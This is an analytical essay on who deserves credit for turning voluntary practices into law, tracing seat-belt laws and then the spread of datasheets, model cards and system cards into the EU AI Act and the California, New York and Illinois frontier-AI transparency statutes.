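Delegation made a practical difference. In the 1990s, repeated waves of publicised enforcement raised belt use by 16 or 17 points in states with primary laws but only five or six in states with secondary ones. The gap in overall use is now small. *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026), the latest survey by the federal road safety agency NHTSA, found that 91.9% of front-seat occupants wore belts in primary-law states and 88.7% in the rest, including New Hampshire, which still lets adults ride unbelted. Many people may now buckle up out of habit rather than because of the police, although states with different laws may also differ in other ways.

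### The case for crediting originators

The argument starts from the premise that nobody can make a practice compulsory until someone has described it. This is nearly true by definition, but lawmakers may write the description themselves, or demand a result and leave others to find the means. Dole's rule required automatic protection without specifying the technology. To encourage new designs, it counted a car that protected its driver by some means other than automatic belts as one and a half cars. If a design came later, the rule was binding before anyone proposed that design.

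The seat belt gives good reason to doubt a second premise, that without this particular originator the description would have come much later or not at all. Inventors in at least three countries had worked on belts before or alongside Bohlin, and an idea that so many people reach would probably have arrived without any one of them. Bohlin's contribution is then the improvement of his belt over the next best one, for as long as it would have taken someone else to match it.

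That difference may still have been large, because a proposal that is unoriginal in outline can supply the detail that makes a rule workable. Volvo had earlier tested a diagonal belt whose buckle sat at the ribcage and damaged the soft organs it was meant to protect. Legislators would have had trouble defending a law that forced people to wear it.

Finally, the argument depends on the assumption that an actor who was necessary for a result deserves credit for it. But many actors were necessary, including the Volvo president who hired Bohlin and asked for a better belt. A law can also be only loosely linked to the proposal. The 1968 rule required lap and shoulder belts, which is much less specific than Bohlin's geometry.

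### The case for crediting codifiers

A voluntary practice leaves out everyone who declines it, and how much this matters depends on how many people decline and who they are. In 1984, about 86% of Americans in surveyed cars were not wearing seat belts. In surveys from 1981 to 1983, the CDC found that people who smoked, binged on alcohol or drove drunk were more likely than others to go without a belt. If the people who refuse a safeguard tend to be those who need it most, much of the danger can remain even when voluntary use is high.

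The argument then assumes that a law reaches the people who declined, which is true only if its drafters chose to cover them. New York's seat belt law applied to people in front seats and children under ten, so an adult in the back could still ride unbelted.

It also assumes that people subject to a law obey it. Seat belt use in New York fell by eleven points within six months of the first survey. In 1987, a highly visible police campaign in Elmira, New York, raised use there from 49% to 77%. The legislature had not changed the legal duty, so the police and those who publicised the campaign can claim credit for that increase.

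The most serious doubt is whether people would have behaved the same way without the law. Abbott and colleagues mention several major treaties that partly wrote down existing custom. New York's law did more than write down what people already did, since belt use was only 16% before it took effect. The 1968 fitting rule is harder to judge. Ford and Chrysler had offered lap belts since the mid-1950s and Volvo fitted belts as standard, so some of the cars that complied would have had belts anyway. Without figures for new cars in 1967, we cannot say how many.

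A law that changes nothing at first can still matter later because a legal duty, as Abbott and colleagues stress, does not lapse when preferences change. Without that duty, a company that fits seat belts can stop when sales fall or a new president takes over.

### What "credit" measures

Both arguments are partly true, but giving each actor a share of the credit doesn't settle them. Suppose 100 people survive crashes because a good seat belt exists and a law made them wear it. All 100 would have died if either the belt or the law had been missing. The designer and the legislature can therefore each claim to have saved 100 lives, though only 100 people survived.

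Estimates of lives saved do not solve this problem. Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA* reports an estimated 329,715 lives saved by seat belts in the United States from 1960 to 2012. The underlying study, Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (2015), includes equipment that carmakers installed before a federal standard required it. The total covers lives saved by belts regardless of who was responsible for people wearing them.

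"Credit" in these arguments covers at least four things. Novelty is how far a proposal differs from what was already available, and Bohlin's was modestly novel. Uptake is how many actors follow the practice, and surveys before and after a law can show how much of it came with the law. Coverage is the share of relevant actors whom a rule binds. It became nearly complete for US carmakers in 1968, when most drivers still did not wear their belts. Enforceability is what an outside body can do about a breach, and it differs even between states with the same requirements for drivers. An actor can contribute a great deal to one of these and nothing to another. Traffic Safety Now, for example, added no novelty and had no power to enforce anything, but its lobbying did much to extend the laws' coverage.

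## How model documentation began

In early 2018, machine learning had no standard way to document a dataset or a trained model. By the end of that year, five groups of researchers had each proposed one. Their papers cite each other and name the industries they borrowed from, so it is easier to tell who played which role than it was for the seat belt.

### Five proposals in one year

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) took the idea for *Datasheets for Datasets* from electronics, where every component, however simple, comes with a datasheet that gives its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The researchers argued that a biased dataset can upset a machine-learning system, just as a faulty capacitor can upset a whole circuit. Their datasheet is a list of questions for the people who build a dataset, such as why they built it, how they collected the data and which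 uses they would advise against.

They tested the questions on product teams at two large US technology companies. The teams tended to avoid questions about law and ethics when these had their own section, so the researchers moved them into the other sections. On the advice of lawyers, they also stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for the relevant facts instead.

Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, dealt only with language data. They followed the example of psychology and medicine, where researchers report standard facts about the people they study. A data statement describes the people who produced the text or speech, including their age, gender and native language, and the people who labelled it. In one of their hypothetical cases, a hospital in Abuja installs American software that looks for disease outbreaks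 in tweets. The software discards most local tweets because one component was trained only on edited US and British text and classifies Nigerian English as "not English". A data statement for that component would have warned the hospital's staff.

*The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) was modeled on the food label. The US Congress had made "Nutrition Facts" compulsory on many foods in 1990, and most of the research Holland and her colleagues reviewed found that the label helped shoppers. Their label for datasets has seven modules, from basic facts such as file size to charts that compare the data with a census. Software can produce some of them. Gebru and her co-authors opposed automating datasheets because they wanted the questions to make a dataset's creators think.

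Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, all then or formerly at IBM, based *FactSheets* (2018) on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which a manufacturer states that its product meets a standard, usually based on its own tests. They wanted to document whole services because a speech translation service, for example, may combine several models, and the combined system can be unsafe even if each model is safe.

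Mitchell and colleagues posted their paper on model cards in October 2018. They cited the electronics datasheet too, by way of Gebru's paper, and based their section on unsuitable uses partly on the warning labels on food and toys. For their main demand, separate results for different groups of people, they pointed to medicine, where US Food and Drug Administration rules had already required drug companies to break down clinical trial results by age, race and gender since 1998.

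### Who came first

For datasets, Gebru and colleagues have the best claim to be the originators, since they posted a full draft on 23 March 2018. Bender and Friedman had presented their version at three universities in November 2017, but only people who attended those talks could have used it.

It is less clear who first proposed documentation for models. When Holland and colleagues described the datasheets draft in May 2018, they said it covered pretrained models and commercial programming interfaces as well as datasets. The later version covers only datasets. Mitchell and her co-authors were therefore probably not the first to suggest a document for models. Like Bohlin's seat belt, their model card was a modest novelty with useful details. It was the first to give model documentation its own format, with sections designed for models and a demand for results by group.

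The groups behind these proposals overlapped, so Bender and Friedman were only partly right to call the proposals "converging" and independent. Timnit Gebru co-wrote both *Datasheets for Datasets* and the model cards paper, and the datasheets paper thanks both Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell for feedback. Still, so many people were working on the problem at once that some kind of model documentation would probably have appeared without any one of them.

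The originators disagreed about whether documentation should be compulsory. Bender and Friedman wanted data statements to be required for system documentation in universities, companies and government, and for academic publication. But they worried about standardizing data statements too soon, and advised waiting until they were in wide use. In another of their imagined cases, a professional association makes data statements compulsory in 2028, and the number of papers from under-represented regions soon falls because reviewers reject those with inadequate statements.

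Arnold and colleagues preferred FactSheets to be voluntary at first. They expected customers and peer pressure to turn them into a de facto requirement, as had happened with Energy Star labels on appliances. They thought outside certification would probably suit only the services with the highest stakes. Their reasons were partly commercial. They argued that publishing a FactSheet could help a supplier win customers' trust and so gain an advantage over its competitors.

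### What a model card contains

Mitchell and colleagues proposed nine sections, which developers could adapt:

1. **Model details:** who built the model, when, its version and type, and its licence.
2. **Intended use:** the uses and users the developers had in mind, and uses to avoid.
3. **Factors:** whatever may change performance, such as the people involved, the camera or the lighting.
4. **Metrics:** how the developers measured performance, and why they chose those measures.
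5. **Evaluation data:** the data they tested the model on.
6. **Training data:** the data the model learned from.
7. **Quantitative analyses:** the test results, for each factor alone and for combinations of factors.
8. **Ethical considerations:** sensitive data, possible harms and what the developers did about them.
9. **Caveats and recommendations:** remaining concerns, including groups missing from the tests.

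The seventh section contains the card's main demand. Suppose a developer tests a program that finds faces in photographs on 1,000 people, with these results:

| Group | People | Faces missed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter-skinned men | 400 | 4 | 1% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 300 | 6 | 2% |
| Darker-skinned men | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| Darker-skinned women | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 44 | 4.4% |

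The developer could truthfully advertise an accuracy of 95.6%. Separate error rates would reveal a problem, whether split by gender (1.3% for men and 9% for women) or by skin tone (1.4% for lighter skin and 11.3% for darker skin). But only splitting the results by both at once shows that the program misses almost a third of darker-skinned women. These numbers are invented, but real programs have performed as badly. Gebru and colleagues cite a test of three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were almost perfect on lighter-skinned men and wrong on up to 33% of darker-skinned women.

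Error rates measured on small groups are uncertain. If a test on 100 people finds an error rate of 30%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 39%. Mitchell and colleagues therefore asked developers to publish confidence intervals, which give this range, with their results.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" also called for cards to separate different kinds of error. Its sample card covered a program that detects smiles. When the program reported a smile, it was wrong more often for older men than for other groups, and it missed many real smiles on men in general. The paper concluded that the program might be suitable for finding "fun moments" in a photo collection, but less suitable where the absence of a smile matters. The card had no results by race or skin type because the public dataset behind it recorded neither. A developer who wants to report results by group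 must first obtain data about those groups, which can be expensive and can intrude on people's privacy.

Mitchell and her co-authors acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. They doubted that anyone could soon standardize cards enough to prevent misleading ones, so they also recommended other checks, including outside audits. They let companies keep training data secret, provided that the card gave basic facts about the groups in the data.

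### Early adopters and organizational platforms

The model cards paper included a second sample card, for a program that scores how "toxic" an online comment is. The program's first version had performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". The program was already part of a working product, Perspective API, but a sample card in a research paper is closer to a demonstration than to ordinary use of model cards. Google later published a collection of example cards and, in 2020, a software toolkit for making them. Google is the most likely first adopter, though the idea came from its own staff.

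Adoption by a competitor is better evidence that the practice was spreading. OpenAI's *Model Card* for a component of its image generator DALL·E, released in February 2021, states at the start that it follows Mitchell's paper. Datasheets had spread sooner. One group of academics released a dataset with a datasheet in June 2018, less than three months after the first draft of the datasheets paper, and by January 2020 Microsoft, Google and IBM were trying datasheets out in their product teams, according to Gebru and colleagues. As recently as 2026, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommended that organisations admit no training dataset to their registries without a datasheet.

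Several of the originators acted as norm entrepreneurs through talks and public drafts, and also found larger platforms. The Partnership on AI, which brings together companies, researchers and campaign groups, started a project called ABOUT ML to write documentation guidance for the whole industry. The project held a workshop in April 2019 and built on datasheets, model cards and FactSheets. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who co-wrote the model cards paper, also co-wrote the project's paper later that year. The Partnership was a norm entrepreneur for practices it had not originated. It could advise its members but not require them to publish anything.

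Hugging Face had more practical power because developers use its website to share their models. It made the card a standard part of each model's page, so developers who upload a model have an obvious place to describe it, and visitors can see when the description is missing. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of about 32,000 cards on the site, lists the company's other efforts, including a tool for writing cards, a guidebook and an online course. Mitchell later joined the company.

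The norm suited Hugging Face's business, since people are more likely to use a stranger's model if they know what it does. Developers may benefit too, as the 2024 analysis found that cards had a moderate effect on downloads. But a website can provide a card template much more easily than it can make developers complete it.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS (2022), introduced similar documents, called "AI Service Cards", for three products, including one that matches faces. Its stated reason was to provide "the transparency that customers are asking for". This is close to what IBM's researchers had predicted in 2018, although a company's announcement is weak evidence of its motives.

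By 2024, when NTIA surveyed the field, developers often stated in their model cards that they had written them to conform to Mitchell's paper. NTIA's examples come from three competitors, Google (PaLM 2), OpenAI (GPT-4) and Meta (Llama 2). The citations suggest that these companies expected readers to regard the paper as an authority, which is some evidence of a norm. They do not prove that the companies did what the paper recommended.

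### Three origins of the system card

The term "system card" came into use in 2022 for three rather different documents.

Meta published the first system card in February 2022. In *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, Procope, Cheema and colleagues proposed an interactive page with a diagram of all the system's parts, links to a model card for each model, and a demonstration of how the system handles a sample input. They wrote that they were inspired by earlier documents, including model cards, datasheets and FactSheets. The first example, described in Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), covered the ranking of posts in Instagram's feed. Instagram already had model cards, which Meta called "a broadly accepted standard for model documentation", but Meta wanted something that ordinary users could understand and that showed how the models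 worked together.

A month later, two researchers at the University of Houston used the same name for the results of an audit. *System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) proposes a scorecard for software that helps decide matters such as bail and credit. Its 56 criteria are arranged in a grid, with four rows for a system's data, model, code and overall operation, and four columns for development, assessment, mitigation and assurance. The researchers drew the criteria from a literature review and improved them with a panel of experts. The scorecard would show how well a system had met a set of tests, whereas a Meta system card explains how a product works.

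OpenAI's version accompanied DALL·E 2, which makes images from written descriptions. The company titled the document "Risks and Limitations" and named the file "system-card". According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 179*, the risks it listed included disinformation, explicit images, and gender and racial bias. The document also covered harm the product might do without being misused. A press report in the AI Incident Database quotes the document's warning that merely demonstrating the technology could lead others to invest more in it.

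IBM's researchers proposed documenting a whole system before any of these groups did. They called their 2018 proposal FactSheets, and Meta's paper credits them for the idea. The new name caught on more than FactSheets did, partly because OpenAI used it for its best-known products.

### From fairness to dangerous capabilities

In March 2023, OpenAI attached a system card to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The card's summary begins with safety problems, such as convincing but false text, a greater ability to give illicit advice, "dual-use" abilities that could serve peaceful or harmful ends, and "risky emergent behaviors". OpenAI then describes how it prepared the model for release, including work with outside experts, and admits that the protections "remain brittle in some cases".

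OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (October 2023) shows how the methods had changed too. Mitchell and her co-authors wanted developers to run a model on a fixed set of test data and compare its errors across groups. OpenAI also used test sets, but it relied heavily on red teaming, in which people try to make a system do something harmful. For example, its testers asked for pictures that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They found little risk, partly because the pictures were scientifically wrong.

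In the DALL·E 3 system card, fairness had become one subject among several. OpenAI reported that the model tended by default to show people who looked white, female and young, and changed the system's instructions to produce more variety. This finding concerns who appears in the pictures, and the card has no table of error rates for different groups of users. The type of product may partly explain the change. A smile detector is either right or wrong, so a tester can count its mistakes for each group, but a request for "a portrait of a veterinarian" has no single correct result.

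OpenAI gave another reason in its advice to NTIA, arguing that documents should usually cover a whole system because a model's effects also depend on how people use it, who has access to it and how the company watches for abuse. This is a good argument for describing more than the model, but it does not explain why a developer should disclose less about the model itself. The GPT-4 report withheld the model's size and how OpenAI had built its training dataset, citing competition and safety. This excuse suggests a norm existed by Finnemore and Sikkink's test, since OpenAI would hardly have needed to give a reason if nobody expected such details.

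### Descendants or namesakes

OpenAI has acknowledged model cards as an inspiration for its system cards. In a footnote to the DALL·E 3 document, OpenAI writes that the document "takes inspiration from the concepts of model cards and system cards" and cites Mitchell's paper, Meta's announcement and its own document for DALL·E 2. The same footnote appears in OpenAI's *GPTV System Card* (2023), for the version of GPT-4 that can interpret images. Meta also named model cards as an inspiration, so the acknowledgements link the system cards of 2023 to the 2018 paper both directly and through Meta.

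OpenAI's system cards are also related to model cards in content. In the model card's eighth section, Mitchell and colleagues asked developers to describe possible harms, the steps taken to reduce them, and any especially risky uses. System cards largely answer the same questions at much greater length.

The link is weaker for the seventh section, which mattered most to Mitchell and her colleagues. OpenAI's wording also suggests some distance from their paper, since its 2021 card was "following" the paper and its 2023 cards only took "inspiration" from it. The emphasis moved even at Google, where a later guide, *Explore a model card*, sorts the usual contents under four headings: a summary of the model, its usage and limitations, its implementation, and evaluation of its performance and safety. Results for different groups do not appear in any of the headings.

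System cards descend from model cards in the sense that OpenAI credited the earlier form and kept its practice of publishing a model's limits along with the model, but it did not keep the central requirement. The originators of the model card can claim credit for the practice of publishing such a document, but much less for what OpenAI put in it.

Documents called "system cards" also varied in content. In June 2023, three months after the GPT-4 card, Meta (2023) published 22 system cards that explain how Facebook and Instagram choose what to show their users. Either kind would have satisfied a law that simply required a company to publish "a system card."

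## How model documentation entered EU and US state law

EU and California laws list the information that developers must record or publish, but leave the choice of document to them rather than simply requiring "a system card". How much of the model card became binding therefore depends on what information the laws list and who may read it.

### Where the AI Act names model cards

The EU's AI Act begins with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain the law's aims but impose no duties. *Recital 89* recommends encouraging developers of free and open-source tools and components to follow "widely adopted documentation practices, such as model cards and data sheets". This is meant to help companies that build on one another's work share information.

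The recital excludes general-purpose models, including GPT-4 and the other models described in the best-known system cards. It would cover, for example, an open-source version of Mitchell's smile detector. Under the recital, developers of such open-source tools should also not have to meet the duties of other companies in the supply chain. EU legislators therefore mentioned model cards in a passage where they had decided not to impose a duty.

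The words "widely adopted" are still some evidence of a norm. By 2024, when the Act became law, EU legislators thought the practice common enough to cite without explaining it. They may have overstated its adoption, since the large study of model cards published that year found many incomplete.

### Duties for general-purpose models

The binding rules for general-purpose models require documentation but do not mention model cards. The European Commission's text of *Article 53* requires providers to keep two files up to date. One describes the model, its training and its testing, and providers must give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. The other is for downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own products, and must give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do. Providers must also adopt a copyright policy and write a summary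 of the content they used for training, which is the only one of these documents the article requires them to publish.

*Annex XI* lists the minimum contents of the regulators' file. It starts with facts that any model card would include, such as the model's intended tasks, release date and licence. It then covers the architecture and number of parameters, the main design choices, the origin of the data, the computing power used in training and the energy consumed. Some models pose what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning they are capable enough to cause harm across the EU market. Their providers must also describe in detail their evaluations, including the results, and any red teaming.

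The downstream list, in the European Commission's *Annex XII*, is shorter. It omits computing power, energy and design choices, and has no explicit item for test results.

Both lists include the number of parameters, a rough measure of a model's size. A provider can keep that number from the public, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, but must give it to the AI Office on request. It must also give the number to downstream providers, although that duty allows some protection for trade secrets.

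Neither annex requires separate results for different groups of people. Annex XI comes closest by requiring providers to describe any methods they used to detect "identifiable biases" in their data. They can do this without reporting how often the finished model fails for any group.

Providers that release a model under an open-source licence and publish its parameters and architecture need not prepare either file unless the model poses systemic risk.

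### The code of practice and its form

A provider may use the EU's code of practice to show that it meets these duties. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the relevant part in *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025). The chapter offers signatories a Model Documentation Form, which gathers the items in Annex XII and the part of Annex XI that applies to every model. Another chapter covers the extra material on systemic risk.

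Signatories may complete the form or record the same information in another way. They must have the documentation ready when they put the model on the market, update it when the model changes, and keep earlier versions until ten years after launch.

Most people who might read a model card will never see a completed form. The AI Office receives the items it asks for. Downstream providers receive the items intended for them, and can request more if they need it to understand the model or meet their own legal duties. A signatory normally has 14 days to answer. Signatories must publish contact details for these requests, but the chapter only encourages them to consider publishing the documentation.

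Under Article 53, providers may rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act until a harmonised standard (a technical standard written to support EU law) is available. Following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and a provider that rejects it can try to prove compliance by other means. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, by contrast, is legally presumed to comply.

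### High-risk systems and product-safety law

The AI Act has separate documentation rules for high-risk systems, such as software for use in hiring, education or migration. The European Commission's text of *Article 11* requires the provider to prepare technical documentation before putting such a system on the market.

The required contents, listed in the European Commission's *Annex IV*, come closer to what Mitchell and colleagues wanted. Providers must describe their test data, explain why their metrics are appropriate, and report the system's accuracy "for specific persons or groups of persons" on whom they intend it to be used. If the invented face-finding program from the model card example, which missed 4.4% of all faces but 30% of darker-skinned women's, became part of a high-risk system, its provider could not report only the 4.4%. But Annex IV does not specify how finely to divide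 the groups. A provider could report 9% for women and 11.3% for people with darker skin, and argue that it had complied without disclosing the 30%.

Annex IV also calls for "datasheets" on the training data, covering where the data came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it. In 2018, Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets covering much the same points. The similarity suggests that Annex IV drew on their work but doesn't prove it, because Annex IV's datasheets also cover training methods, which theirs did not, and engineers had used the word "datasheet" for decades.

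These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for many systems on 2 August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the Act. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Omnibus also let somewhat larger companies use a simplified documentation form previously meant for small ones. The National Law Review warned companies against treating the Omnibus as a general pause, and the duties for general-purpose models continue to apply.

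The high-risk rules had a precedent in EU product law as well as in model cards. EU law already required technical documentation for many ordinary products. Hogan Lovells' *Technical documentation obligations for AI providers* gives medical devices, toys and machinery as examples. Article 11 requires providers to combine this documentation with the AI documentation in a single set. Much of Annex IV also follows product law. Providers must include signed test reports, photographs of a product's markings, a list of the harmonised standards they applied and a declaration that the system conforms to EU law. For some systems, a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products, will examine the file. Mitchell's paper contains no counterpart to these requirements.

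A company could therefore complete an excellent model card and still fall short of Annex IV. In *TechOps*, Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues (2025) concluded that neither model cards nor similar templates fully meet the Act's requirements, partly because they do not follow a system through its whole life. Lucaj and colleagues were introducing their own templates, so they had some interest in finding gaps. But Annex IV does require a plan for monitoring the system after release, and none of the nine sections of a model card has a place for one.

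AI documentation had already borrowed from product regulation in 2018, when IBM researchers based FactSheets on suppliers' declarations of conformity. But the EU would probably have required documentation for high-risk AI even if nobody had proposed model cards, because it already required documentation for other products, such as toys.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California turned to model documentation after a more demanding bill failed. State Senator Scott Wiener proposed that bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have prohibited the release of any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the later bill, penalties for models that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety would have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used in training for a first offence and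 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the fines would have been up to $20 million for a first offence and $60 million for later ones.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In the veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller ones might be as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener, however, that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and asked for rules based on evidence.

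Newsom then commissioned a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. Its final report, in June 2025, argued for transparency and compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which had concealed from the public what they knew about the dangers of their product. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) noted that Li had lobbied against SB 1047 and that the group's principles were surprisingly close to the vetoed bill.

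Wiener's new bill, SB 53, was at first mostly about protecting whistleblowers. In July 2025, soon after the working group's report, Wiener added transparency reports to the bill and announced that developers would face "no liability" for harm their models caused. The state Senate had already passed the bill 37–0 in May, so that vote is not evidence of support for the transparency reports.

Encode Justice and the two other groups that sponsored SB 53 were norm entrepreneurs for practices that others had originated. The working group was too, although its members, unlike the sponsors, had been asked for advice. To meet opponents' objections, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, and let smaller developers write a shorter report.

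Legislators wrote documentation into law partly because it required less of companies than restricting which models they could release, as SB 1047 would have done. Under SB 53, a company can release a model it considers dangerous if it publishes a truthful summary of its assessments and follows its own safety framework.

### California's transparency report

The duty applies to "frontier developers", those who train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a transparency report no later than the moment they make a new or substantially modified frontier model available to others. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the seven items, in section 22757.12(c) of the state's Business and Professions Code:

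1. the developer's website;
2. a way for a person to contact the developer;
3. the model's release date;
4. the languages it supports;
5. the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images;
6. its intended uses;
7. any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

A developer could answer all of these in one paragraph with a web address, an email address, a date, "English and Spanish", "text", "general assistance", and a sentence forbidding illegal use. The paragraph would not have to mention training data, tests or errors.

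Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took under their frontier safety frameworks.

The law does not specify how detailed a summary must be, even though the Assembly committee had complained that model cards vary widely in depth and that this variation can make some models look safer than others. A large developer could comply with a summary of one page or a hundred. The statute encourages, but does not require, disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice.

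A developer that publishes the required information in a larger document, "including a system card or model card", counts as having complied. Lawyers call this a deemed-compliance clause because it accepts an existing practice as meeting a legal duty. It spares companies from publishing the same facts twice. The document must still contain every item on the list, so Meta's 22 system cards on how Facebook and Instagram choose posts would not qualify unless Meta added those items.

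Developers may black out information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must then describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Such an explanation would once have been evidence of a norm. It is now compulsory, but only for information the law requires developers to disclose. Model size is not included, so a company can keep it secret without explaining why.

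SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable ones made in good faith. This offers some protection against dishonest model cards, but it would not normally cover a false claim about how well a model recognises women's faces.

### New York and Illinois

Both states repeat California's seven items, its four summaries for large developers and its deemed-compliance clause, in almost the same words.

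New York's legislature passed its own version of the RAISE Act in the summer of 2025. Pressure from the technology industry led to a final deal that weakened the requirements and brought them close to California's, as Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on 19 December, and an amending bill then replaced its entire text. Even the legislature's opening findings in the amended version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, follow California's, including the statement that major developers had already made frontier frameworks an industry best practice. Long identical passages are good evidence of copying, as they were in the retail-price laws that Walker studied.

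New York dropped California's sentence encouraging better disclosures and set higher fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The fines apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that publishes no report breaks the law but does not face this penalty. Companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models do not have to report (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

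Illinois follows on the same day. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Daily Herald reported that legislators had modelled it on the California and New York laws. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* keeps the sentence on better disclosures and also requires large developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, so that others can check their claims more easily. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that neither California nor New York requires this.

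A system card alone may not satisfy the new requirement in Illinois. The deemed-compliance clause covers the basic facts and the summaries, but it does not mention the paragraph on format. A large developer that publishes its card as an ordinary PDF may therefore also need to supply a machine-readable version.

### The nine sections compared

The table compares the model card's nine sections with the minimum contents required by EU and California law. "Large" marks items California requires only from large developers, and "systemic" marks items the EU requires only for models with systemic risk.

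| Model card section | EU: general-purpose models | EU: high-risk systems | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model details | Release date, architecture, size, licence | Provider, version, hardware | Website, contact, release date, languages, outputs |
| Intended use | Tasks, acceptable-use policy | Intended purpose, instructions for use | Intended uses, restrictions |
| Factors | None | Groups on whom the provider intends to use it | None |
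| Metrics | Criteria and metrics (systemic) | Metrics and why they suit the system | None |
| Evaluation data | Type, origin and preparation | Main characteristics | None |
| Training data | Type, origin and preparation, plus a public summary | "Datasheets" | None |
| Quantitative analyses | Evaluation results, not by group | Accuracy overall and for specific groups | Results of catastrophic-risk assessments (large) |
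| Ethical considerations | Bias detection in data; red teaming (systemic) | Risks to health, safety and rights, including discrimination | Catastrophic risks and steps taken (large) |
| Caveats and recommendations | Capabilities and limitations | Limitations and foreseeable unintended outcomes | None |

All of the rules kept the section on intended use, which takes little effort to write and helps developers because they can point to it when a customer misuses the model. Only the EU's rules for high-risk systems kept results by group. California's legislators also dropped both sections on data, although the working group had recommended more openness about how developers manage risk.

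The laws also cover energy consumption and assessments of catastrophic risk, which Mitchell and colleagues did not ask for. The risk assessments correspond to the dangerous-capability tests that OpenAI and others had begun to describe in system cards. California's list can seem both ambitious and thin because a large developer must summarise its tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons, but need not publish any error rates for ordinary use.

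The laws and the original paper were also written for different kinds of models. The smile detector and the comment-scoring program in Mitchell's sample cards are far below California's computing threshold, and neither is a general-purpose model.

### How tightly each text binds

On the scale of Abbott and colleagues, the texts might grade like this:

| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
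|---|---|---|---|
| Recital 89 | None | Low | None |
| Article 53 with Annexes XI and XII | High | Moderate | High |
| Code of practice, Transparency chapter | Low | High | Moderate |
| Article 11 with Annex IV | High, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Moderate | High |
| California | High | High for basic facts, low for summaries | Low to moderate |
| New York | High, from January 2027 | As in California | Moderate |
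| Illinois | High, from January 2027 | Slightly above California | Moderate |

The code is the most precise of the EU texts on general-purpose models and among the least binding. Article 53 gets only a moderate grade for precision because its annexes name subjects but don't always specify how to measure them. Annex XI, for example, requires a known or estimated figure for energy use, but in 2026 the Commission was still asking companies and experts how to measure it, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. Two providers could therefore use different methods and report figures that aren't comparable. The Commission can fix this itself, since the Act empowers it to set calculation methods and amend both annexes. Delegation is high because of that power and the AI Office's right to demand documents.

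California's legislature delegated much less authority. The Attorney General can sue, and a court would then decide whether a summary was adequate, but no agency can prescribe what a summary must contain. Until a court rules, large developers decide for themselves what counts as a summary. Legislators also removed a provision that would have let the Attorney General change by regulation which developers the law covers. An office within New York's Department of Financial Services will implement that state's law, and in Illinois, independent auditors will check large developers' compliance every year from 2028.

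### Model card, system card or habit

California's statute names the model card, which is the strongest reason to think the state codified it, but the words have almost no legal effect. Without the phrase "including a system card or model card", a card would still have qualified as "a larger document". The phrase shows that legislators knew about the practice and wanted the law to accommodate it. That is good evidence that the practice influenced the law, but weak evidence that legislators adopted Mitchell's requirements.

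The required contents suggest that California codified different practices for large and smaller frontier developers. Large developers must summarise their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators, so for them the law codified the outline of the later system card. Smaller developers have to publish little beyond the card's first two sections, so for them it codified the habit of publishing something at launch.

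The EU's Annexes XI and XII require far more of a model card's contents than California does, but most of it goes only to regulators and business customers. A confidential file can help a regulator and may contain franker answers than a public one, but it does not help prospective users choose a model, which a model card should do.

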